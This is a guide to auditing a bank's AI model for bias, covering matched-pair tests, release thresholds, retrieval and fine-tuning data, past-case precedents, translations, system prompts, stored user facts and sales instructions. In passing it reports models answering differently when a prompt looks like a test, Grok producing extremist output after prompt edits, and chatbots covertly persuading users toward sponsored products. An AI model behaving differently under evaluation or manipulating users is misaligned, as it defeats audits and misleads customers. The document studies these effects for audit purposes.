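US employment regulators screen for discrimination with the four-fifths rule, which compares the rates at which two groups succeed. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The rule is simple and well known, so organisations may want to apply it to their assistants.

The four-fifths rule works badly for rare outcomes. If one group gets refunds 2.1% of the time and another 2.6%, the ratio is 0.81, which barely passes. If the rates are 49.5% and 50%, the ratio is 0.99, although in both cases five more people in every thousand miss out. The ratio also changes if you count refusals instead of refunds. In the first example, the refusal rates are 97.9% and 97.4%, which give a ratio of 0.99. With 1,000 complaints in each group, that example would compare 21 refunds with 26, and one fewer refund in the first group would turn the pass into a failure.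 Yet rates of 40% and 50% pass with a ratio of exactly 0.8, although 100 more people in every thousand miss out.

The ratio is still worth reporting, because getting a fifth fewer refunds may matter to a group even when refunds are rare. But the report should also give both rates, the gap in percentage points, and the number of people affected. Priest notes that under the regulators' guidelines, smaller differences can also amount to discrimination.

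### Why published audits disagree

A buyer may find that published tests of a model disagree even about which group it favours. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compared eight earlier audits of decisions by language models. Two found that the models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed audits, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred candidates with female names when choosing from a group, but proposed lower salaries for women when setting pay for one person at a time.

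Lukk suspected that the form of the question was responsible, and tested this on 14 models with 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them. In the ratings, claimants with Black, Hispanic and Asian names scored 0.05 to 0.09 points higher than those with White names. In the rankings, claimants with Asian names placed 0.067 places below those with White names, and those with Black names showed no detectable gap. These effects are small, but an auditor who used only ratings would have reported a bias in favor of claimants with Asian names, and one who used only rankings would have reported a bias against them.

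The results also depended on how obvious the test was. When appeals differed only in the names, nearly every model split the money equally. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving each claimant a different story, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often with each story. The typical model split the money equally in only 2% of these race comparisons, and the average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be noise, because the average ignores the direction of each model's gap, so chance differences don't cancel out.

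Models may answer differently when a prompt looks like a test. Gao and Kreiss found some direct evidence of this in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), where models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to testing and gender. Realistic detail can produce larger gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), four open models showed gaps of less than 2% in a simple hiring test. Adding a description of a real company produced racial gaps of 6% to 9% in three leading commercial models, in favour of Black candidates.

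Equal treatment in an obvious test doesn't prove that a model has a hidden bias. Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's comparison on hiring, lending and medical triage with five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models gave equal ranks to all applications that differed only in the race suggested by the name. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications. The instructions in this test also explicitly allowed ties, which made them easier to give.

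In the disguised comparisons, Vohra and Ravikiran found no reversal between ratings and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, although applicants with Black names kept a small advantage in hiring ratings, about half the size of the one Lukk found. The order of the applications mattered at least as much as race appeared to, and being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 places.

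Measuring whether a model has recognised a test is also difficult. When the five models chose from a list of possible purposes, the list itself suggested the answer. They picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for 70% of the disguised comparisons, but also for 74% of a control set with no demographic contrast. When asked an open question, they mentioned a fairness test for only 2% of the disguised comparisons.

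The most useful test for the bank has the same form as the assistant's real work. If the assistant decides one complaint at a time, the tester should give it one complaint at a time, with the bank's own system prompt and documents. If staff use the assistant to decide which complaints to handle first, a ranking test matters, and the tester should vary the order of the complaints and include some that differ in more than the customer's name.

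### Finding more cases, and using fewer queries

A crowd audit asks ordinary people for help, because experts may not think of every kind of case that needs testing. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, collected 506 everyday scenarios in which GPT-5.4 made different choices when playing people of different races, gender identities or political views. They searched for such differences deliberately, so the number doesn't measure how common bias is. They then showed 500 US adults pairs of cases drawn from 306 of the scenarios and asked which case in each pair was more deserving of review.

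People prioritized high-stakes cases and cases in which every member of a simulated group made the same choice. The size of the gap affected their priorities only for political views. Their comments also raised concerns that a statistical screen would miss, such as a trivial choice at a fishing tournament that portrayed Native Americans as unsociable. But two people who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance, and some dismissed a difference because it matched a stereotype they held. Crowds are therefore better at suggesting what to test than at deciding whether a result is acceptable. The bank could show pairs of answers to customers from the groups concerned and record every objection, including those that only one person raises.

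*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use fewer queries when estimating how much better a system ranks cases for one group than for another. The method trains two small models to imitate the system's answers so far, one with the largest gap between groups that fits those answers and the other with the smallest. It then queries the system on the cases where the two models differ most, and repeats both steps until the two gaps are close together. On a hate-speech detector with a bias that the researchers had built in, the method came within 0.02 of the true gap after 144 queries, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. The reduction was smaller on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, from 1,748 queries to 340.

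The method needs numerical scores, the correct answer for every case and the group each person belongs to. It could suit an assistant that scores essays or sorts complaints by urgency, especially if the organisation repeats the audit often. It is less useful for a chatbot that answers in prose. It also measures accuracy across groups rather than whether one customer's answer changes.

### Setting a release threshold

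Before it sees any results, an organisation should decide what result would stop a launch. It should not launch just because the test finds no statistically significant gap, since a small test will nearly always find none. A test with 50 pairs, 5% of which disagree, would usually find no significant gap even if every disagreement went against the same group.

It is better to set a maximum gap and require the test to rule out anything larger, which statisticians call an equivalence test. The bank passes if the whole range of plausible values for the gap (normally the 90% confidence interval) lies within the limit. If the limit is one percentage point, 5% of pairs disagree and the true gap is zero, the bank needs about 4,300 pairs for an 80% chance of passing. If the result is inconclusive, the bank needs more cases. Vohra and Ravikiran added 12,000 ranked applications to their hiring test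 before they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest one Lukk had reported for any group. They could not rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage.

None of these studies offers a limit that suits every decision. One way to set a limit is to convert percentages into numbers of people. Suppose the bank handles 200,000 refund requests a year, half from each of two groups. A half-point gap means 500 more people in one group go without a refund. If 5% of pairs disagree, about 10,000 requests a year could go the other way with different wording. The bank can also test its staff on a sample of the same pairs to see how consistent they are, though matching a poor existing process would be a weak reason to launch.

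The bank might then require a gap between groups of no more than one point, no more disagreement than among its staff, and a clear response to documented bank errors. A pension assistant would need stricter limits, since its mistakes cost more and are harder to undo. A single answer that could cause serious and permanent harm should stop the launch until somebody explains it, whatever the averages are. The bank should repeat the test whenever it adds a fix for bias or the model, system prompt or documents change.

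## Auditing the data behind the answers

A matched-pair test can show that the bank's assistant refunds one group less often, but not why. The cause may be in material the bank can read: the documents the assistant searches, the examples the bank used to fine-tune the model, the past decisions it gives the model as precedent, and its translations.

### Documents used for retrieval

The audit should start from real questions, because a bad page does no harm if retrieval never finds it. Staff can take a couple of hundred logged questions on the highest-ranked answer types and, for each one, note what the bank's documents contain, which passages retrieval supplied, and what the answer used. They should count expired passages, passages that contradict each other, and relevant ones that retrieval missed. A typical fault is an answer that quotes last year's refund deadline. Staff can then delete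 superseded pages, give the rest a date and an owner, and rewrite pages that retrieval can't find.

Comparing the store, the retrieved passages and the answers also shows where a skew enters. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with biographies of historical figures in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They asked models to choose between a man and a woman who both fitted the question, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for an influential philosopher. Converted to percentages, their scores show that about 75% of the stored biographies and 90% of the top search results were of men. Llama 3.1 8B picked the man 54% of the time on its own and 90% with one retrieved biography. On political questions, where the store was balanced, retrieval reduced the skew, lowering the share of liberal answers from 86% to 65%.

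Retrieval also changed which questions models would answer. Mistral 7B refused every gender question when given no documents, but fewer than 1% when given one, so testing a model without retrieval can poorly predict how an assistant that uses retrieval will behave.

Zhao and colleagues found that a simple formula often predicts the skew of the answers:

R = b + w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ

E₁ is the average skew of the passages in first place, w₁ is how strongly the model responds to that place, and b is mainly the model's own bias. The formula worked on untested mixes of documents in 17 of 24 settings, and the researchers used it to reorder passages so that the predicted skew was close to zero. A bank might do this when several accounts suit a customer equally well, but it should not reorder passages about a refund rule, because the correct passage should come first whomever it favours.

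Documents can also slant an answer without containing anything false. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,907 questions, giving them left-, centre- and right-leaning news articles on the same event for each. They split the articles' content into single facts and marked as slanted those that appeared on only one side and might sway a reader. Eight open models reproduced between 41% and 66% of the slanted facts, depending on the model and the side, and newer or larger models did no better. Instructing Qwen2 7B to be neutral reduced the share of slanted facts in its answers from 10.0% to 6.7%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary facts that the answers covered from 54.0% to 42.8%. People agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted.

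The counting method should be easier to apply to a credit card than to the news. Staff can list every benefit, cost and condition in the bank's documents, then count how often each appears in answers to questions about the card. If the cashback appears in nine answers out of ten and the annual fee in only four, the two are probably on different pages. Putting them in the same passage makes retrieval less likely to supply one without the other.

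Some evidence suggests that retrieval reduces stereotyping even when nobody has balanced the documents. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) added passages from Wikipedia or general web pages to Llama 3 8B's prompts, and its overall bias score fell from 2.72 to about 2.3. The score fell for nine of ten types of bias but rose for socioeconomic status, which would matter to a bank. When the model also reasoned step by step, retrieval raised the overall score from 2.77 to about 3.5. *No Free Lunch* (2024) found that retrieval made models less fair even with carefully curated documents. The models were mostly small and the studies measured different things, so the safest course is to run the matched-pair test twice, with retrieval on and off.

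### Examples used for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on an organisation's own material, such as several thousand old chats with approved replies. Staff should read a random sample of this material, plus extra examples of the highest-ranked answers. They should count how many examples come from each group and language, how often each group gets a favourable outcome, and how often the reply apologises or offers to pass the case to a person. If the approved replies offer goodwill payments mainly to customers who write formally, the assistant may learn to do the same. The bank can correct or remove those examples and add missing ones before training again. Ratings and logs need the same check if the bank reuses them for training.

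Fine-tuning on harmless examples can still make a model less fair. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, fine-tuned four open models on popular, cleaned sets of ordinary conversations and tested 235 of the resulting versions. Some test questions gave too little information to tell which person they described, so the right answer was "unknown". On these, a quarter of the versions lost at least 13 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy fell most for sexual orientation and nationality, and the categories that had been fairest tended to worsen most. Fine-tuning on programming exercises also did damage.

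The choice of dataset had no consistent effect in these experiments, but the starting model and the training method did. Adapters, which are small trainable parts added inside the model, did less harm than methods that learn a hidden addition to the prompt, so the bank should ask its vendor which method it used.

Screening the examples will not find every problem either. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), fine-tuning on innocent-looking text shifted models' preferences towards particular things, such as pandas or the UK, and filters that searched the text by keyword or meaning detected nothing. The bank therefore needs to run the same matched pairs before and after fine-tuning and compare the results for each group. Cleaning the data is still worthwhile. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that correcting tabular data for bias before fine-tuning improved the results further.

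### Past decisions used as precedent

A bank may show its assistant similar old complaints and their outcomes, hoping for consistent decisions. Yao, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of past cases on 65 borderline requests for refunds, repairs and insurance payments (*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, 2026). With each request, they showed the model three near-copies as past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. In one request, an Airbnb guest complained that the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved it in none of six attempts when the past cases were marked as denied, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved.

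The average pull towards the recorded decisions was 28.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23.3 for GPT-6 Luna and 11.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. There was no detectable average pull for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. But with one set of past cases, approvals on file made Claude Opus 5.5 more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

An old disparity between demographic groups could be passed on in the same way, though Yao and colleagues didn't compare such groups. Suppose the bank charged a customer the £35 late fee because it took a week to process a cancellation, and its policy lets staff decide whether to refund the fee in such cases. Suppose also that, for this same fault, staff have refunded 400 of 500 customers who wrote fluent English and 300 of 500 who did not.

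The assistant now retrieves the three most similar old complaints. Searches can respond to wording as well as content, so we assume that each customer's complaint brings up three from that customer's group. If the assistant copies the majority outcome, a customer gets a refund when at least two of the three earlier customers did. If the group's past refund rate is p, the chance of a refund is p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

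| | Fluent English | Less fluent English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rate in past decisions | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Refund rate if the assistant copies the majority of three cases | 90% | 65% | 25 points |

The assistant would widen the gap even though it knows only how the customer writes. None of the tested models followed past decisions that closely on average. If the effect grows evenly with the share of approvals among the past cases, a model like DeepSeek would turn the 20-point difference into a gap of about 8 points on borderline requests, still far above a one-point limit.

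The bank might instead put a base rate in the system prompt, such as "staff refund 70% of these requests". The same figure then applies to both groups, so it doesn't directly create a gap between them. But the figure would be 80% if staff had treated everyone like the fluent writers, so the old refusals could make refunds less likely for all customers. Using separate rates for each branch or postcode could bring back the gap between the groups.

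Worked examples can have a similar effect on predictions. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), adding examples to a prompt for predicting people's incomes made every model more accurate but also introduced racial bias. Without examples, the models did no better than chance, so they had shown little bias partly because they couldn't do the task.

The bank should audit its past decisions by sampling both refunds and refusals and comparing the groups' refund rates within each type of fault. Overall rates can mislead if one group more often complains about faults that deserve a refund. Two reviewers can then decide the sampled cases again from a plain summary of the facts, without the customer's name or original wording. If they disagree with the recorded outcome, the bank should correct it in the copy the assistant sees or remove the case.

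Yao and colleagues found that two simpler fixes worked poorly. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only from 39.0 to 29.1 points, and warning it that the records might be wrong reduced it to 21.8. Hiding the outcomes caused another problem, because all six Claude and GPT models then approved 13 to 41 points fewer requests when the past cases shown deserved approval than when they deserved denial. This may be because a borderline request looks weak next to a strong one.

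Wrong records also did harm when ordinary keyword search chose the cases. Reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approval rate 24.9 percentage points towards the wrong outcomes. The shift was 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the request.

A bank may do better to leave precedents out of what it gives a model. Compared with providing only the written policy, providing retrieved cases with their intended outcomes reduced agreement with human reviewers by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 points for Sol. If an assistant keeps its own memory of past cases, that memory needs checking too. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists ways such a memory can turn into a bad rule, such as extending full refunds for lost parcels to parcels that customers have signed for.

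### Translations and answers in other languages

Errors in one language can come from a mistranslated page or from a model that is weaker in that language, so the bank should check the two separately. Native speakers can compare a sample of translated passages with the originals and count missing or altered amounts, deadlines and exceptions. They can then ask the assistant the same questions in each language and count answers that are wrong, incomplete or in the wrong language. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) documents answers that switch away from the intended language.

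The best models now show little or no gap between English and some other major languages. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol got 171 of 172 exam questions right in both Spanish and English. Gaps remain in languages with less training text. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page, several Claude models taking a translated general-knowledge test achieved 90% to 96% of their English scores in Bengali, 78% to 91% in Swahili and 53% to 80% in Yoruba.

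Multiple-choice tests may miss problems that appear in a conversation. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that open-ended answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. English answers translated into Hindi scored better than Hindi answers translated into English, so the difference didn't come from bias against Hindi in the grading model. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) found that voice assistants' task completion rates on the phone were 14.7 percentage points lower in Korean than in English and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin. Rates in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were within 3.2 points of the English rate.

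A model can have the same average score in two languages but get different questions wrong. In *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026), four larger open models got 8% to 12% of the questions right in one language but wrong in the other. An audit should therefore compare answers question by question, as in a matched-pair test. It should also include customers who write in a second language. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open-weight models on writing tasks and found substantially worse answers to the least fluent English prompts than to the most fluent.

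An obvious fix is to translate the question and documents into English, let the model answer, and translate the answer back. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), translating Romanian material into English raised a Llama model's accuracy from 18% to 51%, still below the 80% it reached on the English originals. The bank can also label each translated passage with a quality rating before the model uses it, a method that improved answers in *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025). The council with half its benefit pages in Bengali would do better to translate the other half and have a Bengali speaker check the translations.

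Translating a question doesn't help when the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) found that three models answered 89% to 93% of questions correctly on the EU's data protection law but only 29% to 46% on Saudi Arabia's, with no consistent difference between English and Arabic. Supplying the text of the law through retrieval would probably help more. The language of a question can also lead a model to apply the wrong country's rules. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), researchers asked seven models questions in English and Chinese without naming a country, and the language influenced which country's rules the answers assumed. A British bank should check that answers to customers who write in Chinese are based on British rules.

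The test questions should come from native speakers. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese customer service test, criticises machine translations of an English test for their unnatural conversations. If the assistant uses translated documents and tools, the test should include them too, because *SEATauBench* (2026) found that performance in five Southeast Asian languages generally fell when researchers translated more than the conversation.

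### Training data the organisation cannot see

For the model's original training data, the bank depends on what the developer will disclose. It should ask for:

- the main sources of the training text, their languages and the cut-off date
- an account of later training, including who wrote or rated the examples and under what instructions
- bias test results for each group, with the cues, prompts and number of cases
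- accuracy in every language that the bank's customers use
- the starting model, data and method, if a vendor has fine-tuned the model
- notice of each new version, with the old and new test results side by side

The bank can put these requests in the contract, and Colorado law also requires documentation from some developers. Some of the material is already public. Anthropic publishes scores by language for its current models, though it advises customers to test the languages they need. Smaller suppliers may offer much less. Taraghi and colleagues collected the records of more than 830,000 models on Hugging Face, a public library of models, and found that the site enforced no standard format and that any field could be missing.

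The account of later training matters because the effects of that training are hard to predict. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found small demographic effects in models trained only on naturally occurring text. The effects were much larger after developers had trained the models to follow instructions, and they favored female and Black candidates and penalized disabled ones. But Elbouanani and colleagues found that this kind of training reduced bias in their much larger test, which used the names of politicians, countries and companies. The bank therefore needs results for the exact version it will use, on a task like its own.

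Black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, can produce many of those results. Elbouanani and colleagues detected a preference for Western countries without seeing any training data and found that prompting in Chinese or Russian didn't remove it.

Testing can't replace the developer's explanation of what caused a fault. A refund gap might come from the original training text, from later training or from a filter, and each would need a different fix. Testing also can't reveal a fault that no test question covers, or show that the next version will behave the same way. Published test questions may have been in the training data, which can make a model look better than it is, so the bank should keep some of its own test cases unpublished.

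## Auditing prompts, user profiles and commercial instructions

A bank can read every line it wrote in its assistant's system prompt, and it can delete a line to see whether the answers change. This makes the prompt much easier to audit than the model. The same approach works for the facts the assistant stores about each customer and for instructions to promote a product.

### Reading the prompt line by line

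Staff should start with the full text that reaches the model, including anything the vendor adds to the bank's own text, and split it into individual instructions. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, did this with leaked or published prompts from 88 commercial AI products. A language model proposed which instructions protected users and which worked against them, and trained reviewers screened the proposals. Three experts then all had to agree before an instruction counted as harmful. Of the 88 products, 34 had at least one harmful instruction. One such instruction was never to admit to being an AI, and another was to work personal information into answers without explaining where it came from.

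The bank can set a lower threshold than Lin and colleagues, who required unanimity because a wrong label could damage a company's reputation. In an internal review, one person's doubt is reason enough to run a test. Lin and colleagues also left out instructions that are essential to a product's function, but the bank should include them because selling cards may be part of its assistant's purpose.

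The lines in this table are invented, but a bank's prompt could easily contain any of them.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Skew it can cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are Sam, a senior adviser" | Customers may trust the answer as a human expert's | Remove the name and title, then compare how certain the advice sounds and how the assistant answers "Are you human?" |
| Tone | "Match the customer's level of detail" | Customers who write briefly may get less information | Send short and long versions of a question and count the facts in each answer |
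| Refusal rule | "Do not discuss debt" | Customers in difficulty get no help, even with harmless questions | Narrow the rule and compare refusals by topic and group |
| Base rate | "Staff refuse 70% of these requests" | Borderline requests may drift towards refusal | Remove the figure, then try 30% |
| Order of options | "Offer a voucher, a discount or a refund" | The model may favour whichever option comes first | Shuffle the options |
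| Sales goal | "Mention the Gold card where relevant" | Customers hear about a card that doesn't suit them | Remove the line and count recommendations to customers who would do better with another card |
| When a user presses | "If the customer objects twice, offer £10" | Persistent customers get more than those who accept a refusal | Add no objection, one or two to the same case and compare the offers |

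To test a line in a prompt, staff run a fixed set of real questions through the original prompt twice and the edited prompt once, keeping everything else the same. The line matters if clearly more answers change between the original and edited prompts than between the two runs of the original. Two lines can have similar effects, so removing only one may change nothing. Staff should therefore also test removing related lines together.

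### A friendly line that withholds information

The tone instruction in the table looks harmless, which makes it a good example. Suppose staff take 200 questions about refused refunds and write each one as a full message and as a short one with the same facts. They then count how many answers explain how to complain. They try the original line, no line at all, and a new version: "Match the customer's tone. Always give the decision, the reason and how to complain." The results might look like this:

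| Prompt | Full messages | Short messages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original line | 180 of 200 (90%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 35 points |
| Line removed | 172 of 200 (86%) | 152 of 200 (76%) | 10 points |
| Line reworded | 196 of 200 (98%) | 194 of 200 (97%) | 1 point |

Removing the line closes 25 points of the gap, so the other 10 must have another cause, perhaps the model's tendency to answer short messages briefly. The new wording works better than deletion because it specifies what every answer must contain. If customers who are less fluent in English tend to write shorter messages, the original line would create a disparity between groups even though it doesn't mention any group.

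### Keeping versions and retesting

A small edit to a system prompt can change an assistant's stance on a whole subject. In 2025 this happened in public to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts xAI had used on different dates. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the 16 May prompt declined to answer without "neutral statistics".

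In early July, xAI added an instruction for Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Under the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, after more edits to Grok's instructions, its answers to over half of the questions had moved to the right. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An average across all the questions would have hidden some of this movement. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, so the instructions probably caused most of the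 slant.

Grok also shows why the bank needs to control who can edit a prompt and to check what reaches the model. In May 2025 the chatbot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change made to the prompt at about 3:15 one morning. In July Grok praised Hitler, and xAI blamed an update to other code that had brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Requiring another person's approval might have stopped the May change. Somebody would have had to compare the approved prompt with the text in the logs to catch the July one.

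The bank should keep the full text of each version of the prompt, along with its date, author, approver, test results and the reason for the change, and should be able to restore the previous version quickly. After every edit, it should run a fixed set of a few hundred questions. If the edit affects the highest-ranked answers, it should also run the full matched-pair test. Software can save the text and run the questions automatically, so staff only have to write down the reason for the change. This responds to an objection in *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a collection of arguments for and against governing AI through prompts, that extensive documentation of every minor change is unnecessary overhead.

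Old lines in a prompt need review too, because prompts tend to grow. Lin and colleagues found that the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 by the end of 2025. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 prompts from 62 vendors, treats prompt maintenance as a software engineering problem. Each line could have an owner and a review date, like the documents used for retrieval.

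A new model can change the answers even if the prompt stays the same. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. The two releases differed in which users got an answer about abortion and in what the answers contained. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its replies to both the first question and the first message pressing it to take one. Counting refusals as neutral answers hid the change between releases in the average, so a retest should report refusals separately. The researchers could not tell whether xAI had intended the change.

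A bank whose vendor keeps its prompt text secret can still send the model the same questions every week and check for sudden changes in the answers. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a way to detect a hidden change of stance from a model's outputs alone.

### How stored facts about a user change the answers

The facts an assistant stores about a customer can change its answer to the same question. Some differences are useful. Pension advice, for example, should depend on the customer's age but not on their first name.

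OpenAI studied the effect of users' names on its own models in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the person who is chatting, as opposed to people whom a system evaluates, such as loan applicants. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

The researchers took the first messages of real chats, including 1.1 million from paying ChatGPT users, and generated answers for users with different names. Another language model then compared pairs of answers without knowing which user had received which. For a woman's name and a man's, it judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or whether neither would. The measure was

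net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that fit it only in reverse

Subtracting the reverse cases removes differences that arise by chance. Suppose a student asks for project ideas, and the model suggests education half the time and engineering the other half, regardless of the student's name. In a quarter of pairs, the student with a woman's name gets education and the student with a man's name gets engineering. In another quarter the reverse happens, so the net rate is zero.

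For random English messages, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in all six models. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, it exceeded 2% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in answer quality between groups. On the tasks they compared, biases were roughly three to 12 times as large before reinforcement learning, the final stage of training, which rewards preferred answers.

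The low overall rate includes many questions, such as arithmetic, where a stereotype could hardly arise, so the bank should report its own results by type of question. The judging model's ratings also matched people's less closely for race than for gender. A name is only one item in a profile, so the test could not measure the effect of everything a chatbot stores about a user.

Researchers at Princeton came closer to that in November 2026 by using people's own accounts. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races sent ChatGPT questions about candidates, the administration and how to vote. Each person sent every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much answers varied when the setting stayed the same. Two models from different companies then rated the political slant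 of each answer without knowing which setting had produced it.

With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. This small shift is hard to spot because it seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources, and ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers about voting. The results are preliminary and don't identify which stored facts caused the shift. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that a single fact about a user can affect answers on another issue. Grok's answers about guns mirrored the user's position on abortion, though no other system's did.

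Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, looked for differences in ordinary advice. Three models received requests in Spanish from users whose names suggested different sexes and social classes in Chile. The paper recommends testing the cues in a user's profile in combination as well as one at a time.

Most differences were small and not statistically significant. The clearest were in employment advice, where GPT-4o mini's answers were 0.48 standard deviations more positive for users with high-status names. Qwen 2.5's answers were more positive for users with low-status names, while the newer Qwen 3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. A bank therefore can't assume that a bias found in one model will appear in another, or that it will favour the same group. The researchers did not correct for all the comparisons they made across topics, models and measures,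 so the employment result needs repeating.

The career advice study by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues is weaker evidence. GPT-4 hedged more with younger men than with older US-born women, but the difference was only about one hedging word for every two answers. The researchers made 112 comparisons for each model without correcting for multiple testing, and they call their findings exploratory.

The bank can list every field stored for its own assistant and ask whether a human adviser would need it to answer each type of question. It can then send the same questions with an empty profile, with a full one, and with one field changed at a time. If a field changes the answers without improving them, the assistant should not receive it. Switching memory off may not be enough, because according to CITP a model can often still access the user's full name and approximate location.

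### Instructions to sell

Customers probably expect a bank's assistant to recommend the bank's own cards, but they have less reason to expect it to sound impartial while promoting the card that earns the bank the most. An experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows how much a single instruction can matter.

In the comparison of a chatbot with a search engine, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book with the chatbot and 22.4% with the search engine. The chatbot also had instructions to persuade, so the groups differed in both interface and instructions. Another group used a chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 26.8% chose one, which was not significantly more than with the search engine. Most of the effect therefore came from the instruction to persuade. All five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, responded to that instruction similarly.

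Labels did much less to protect people. When the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, a drop of 5.7 percentage points that was not statistically significant. The average score for identifying the promoted books rose from 17.9% to 35.1%, which was still low given that the books were labelled.

Participants could also give up their book for $1. Those steered by the chatbot were about as likely to keep their book as everyone else, so many may have wanted the one it promoted. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. But choosing a free book is a minor decision, and people might examine a credit card or a pension more carefully.

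Expertise may not be enough protection either. Lasser's *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which experts followed an AI agent's secret lean 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Lasser notes that the task was fairly low-stakes and neutral, and expects people to be harder to influence on matters they care about.

Users can sometimes counteract a sales instruction by asking for a different format. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the earlier test of sponsored recommendations on twelve models. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table probably helps because the prices appear side by side. The bank can have the assistant show the fees and interest rates of all suitable cards side by side before recommending one.

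Companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in chats, but in April 2026 Salvi and colleagues described the norms for disclosing it as still emerging. A "Sponsored" label can mark an advertisement below a chatbot's answer, just as it marks separate items on search pages and in online shops. But if the model has instructions to favour a product, the answer's own wording is slanted, and a label on the product doesn't disclose that. Neither does an AI notice, which discloses only the use of AI.

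A clearer disclosure would appear next to the recommendation and state the bank's commercial interest, for example: "This comparison covers only our own cards, and we earn more from the Gold card." The bank should test whether customers understand it. But judging by the book experiment, removing the instruction to persuade would do more good than labelling the recommendations it produces.

### Whether to publish the prompt

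Companies have some good reasons to keep system prompts confidential. A prompt can contain design work that a competitor would copy, or fraud checks that a criminal could learn to avoid. Lin and colleagues accept that secrecy also gives some protection against attackers who try to override the instructions.

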